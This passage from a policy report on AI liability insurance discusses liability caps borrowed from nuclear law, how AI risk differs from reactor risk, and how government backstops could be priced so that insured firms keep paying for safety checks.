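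In 2024, Trout thought that raising the liability cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. The cap was also supposed to be well above what any developer could pay, but Anthropic's cash alone now exceeds $200 billion. A $200 billion cap would lower the value to Anthropic of the safeguard against the $2 trillion disaster from $249 million a year to $200 million, counting only its cash. Because the cap would now weaken the richest developer's incentive to be careful, Congress would have to set it higher and review it often.

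AI differs from nuclear power in other ways that matter for this design:

- **Few companies would share the bill.** Three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. If four developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $5 billion, perhaps just as the accident had frightened away their customers and investors.
- **Responsibility is harder to assign.** A reactor operator controls its plant, but a model's safety also depends on deployers and users. If only the developer were liable, a deployer would have no financial reason to prevent the harm. Trout answers that deployers can do less as AI becomes more autonomous, and he limits the rule to catastrophes and near-catastrophes.
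- **Some developers may be out of reach.** A reactor stays where it is, while anybody can copy a model whose weights are public. An American insurance law would have little hold on a foreign developer that gave its model away.
- **Inspections go out of date faster.** An engineer can return to the same reactor for decades, but a developer may replace its model within months.

The second layer is still worth copying, because it gives the people who understand the technology a reason to watch one another. Because of the other differences, Congress would have to do more than change "reactor" to "model" in the existing law.

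### Public backstops

A government backstop pays losses above a set amount, so insurers can offer cover when many policyholders could have the same accident. Catastrophe bonds can do some of this with private investors' money, which the investors lose if the disaster happens. But investors first need somebody to assess the risk, and the bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

In the earlier example, 1,000 retailers that shared a language model each paid $69,000 a year, mostly to keep capital ready for a 1-in-50 chance of $1 billion in claims. Now suppose the government pays everything above $100 million. It can borrow after a disaster, so it doesn't need to hold $900 million in reserve. The private insurer would charge each retailer about $6,900, with $2,000 for expected claims and $4,900 for capital. A fair charge for the government's share would be $18,000 per retailer. The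 total is $24,900, just over a third of the original $69,000.

The effect on safety depends on how the government sets its $18,000 charge. If $4,000 of staff checks would halve a retailer's expected claims, the private insurer can take $1,000 off its charge for those claims. If the government charges every retailer the same, or nothing, the retailer saves at most that $1,000 (leaving aside capital costs) and won't pay for the checks. Without insurance, the checks would have saved it $10,000. A flat-price backstop would therefore repeat the mistake of the state tank funds and make solvent retailers less careful than a blanket exclusion does.

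Trout makes the same criticism of the federal oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax per barrel. He thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard of any insurance and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program, which they call a straight subsidy, has made policyholders less careful.

CSIS wants Congress to design a backstop now but put it into effect only once there is data on losses. The law should define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides, to avoid years of litigation like that over NotPetya. The prominent insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because the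 government would never have to pay.

A government promise to cover large losses can change behavior before any money is paid out. An insurer whose losses stop at $100 million has less reason to ask which model its customers use. Companies may expect a rescue even without a formal program, and they pay nothing for that implicit protection. With a formal program, the government can at least charge for the protection and require precautions in return.

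The government could charge a multiple of the private premium for expected claims, in this case nine times, instead of a flat price. A retailer that earned a $1,000 discount from its insurer would then save another $9,000 on the backstop, which would make the checks worth buying. Trout mentions prediction markets as another possible source of prices, though they would need much more development. Private premiums are simpler to use, but they work only if the insurer has enough of its own money at risk to have a reason to find out whether anyone is checking the chatbot.
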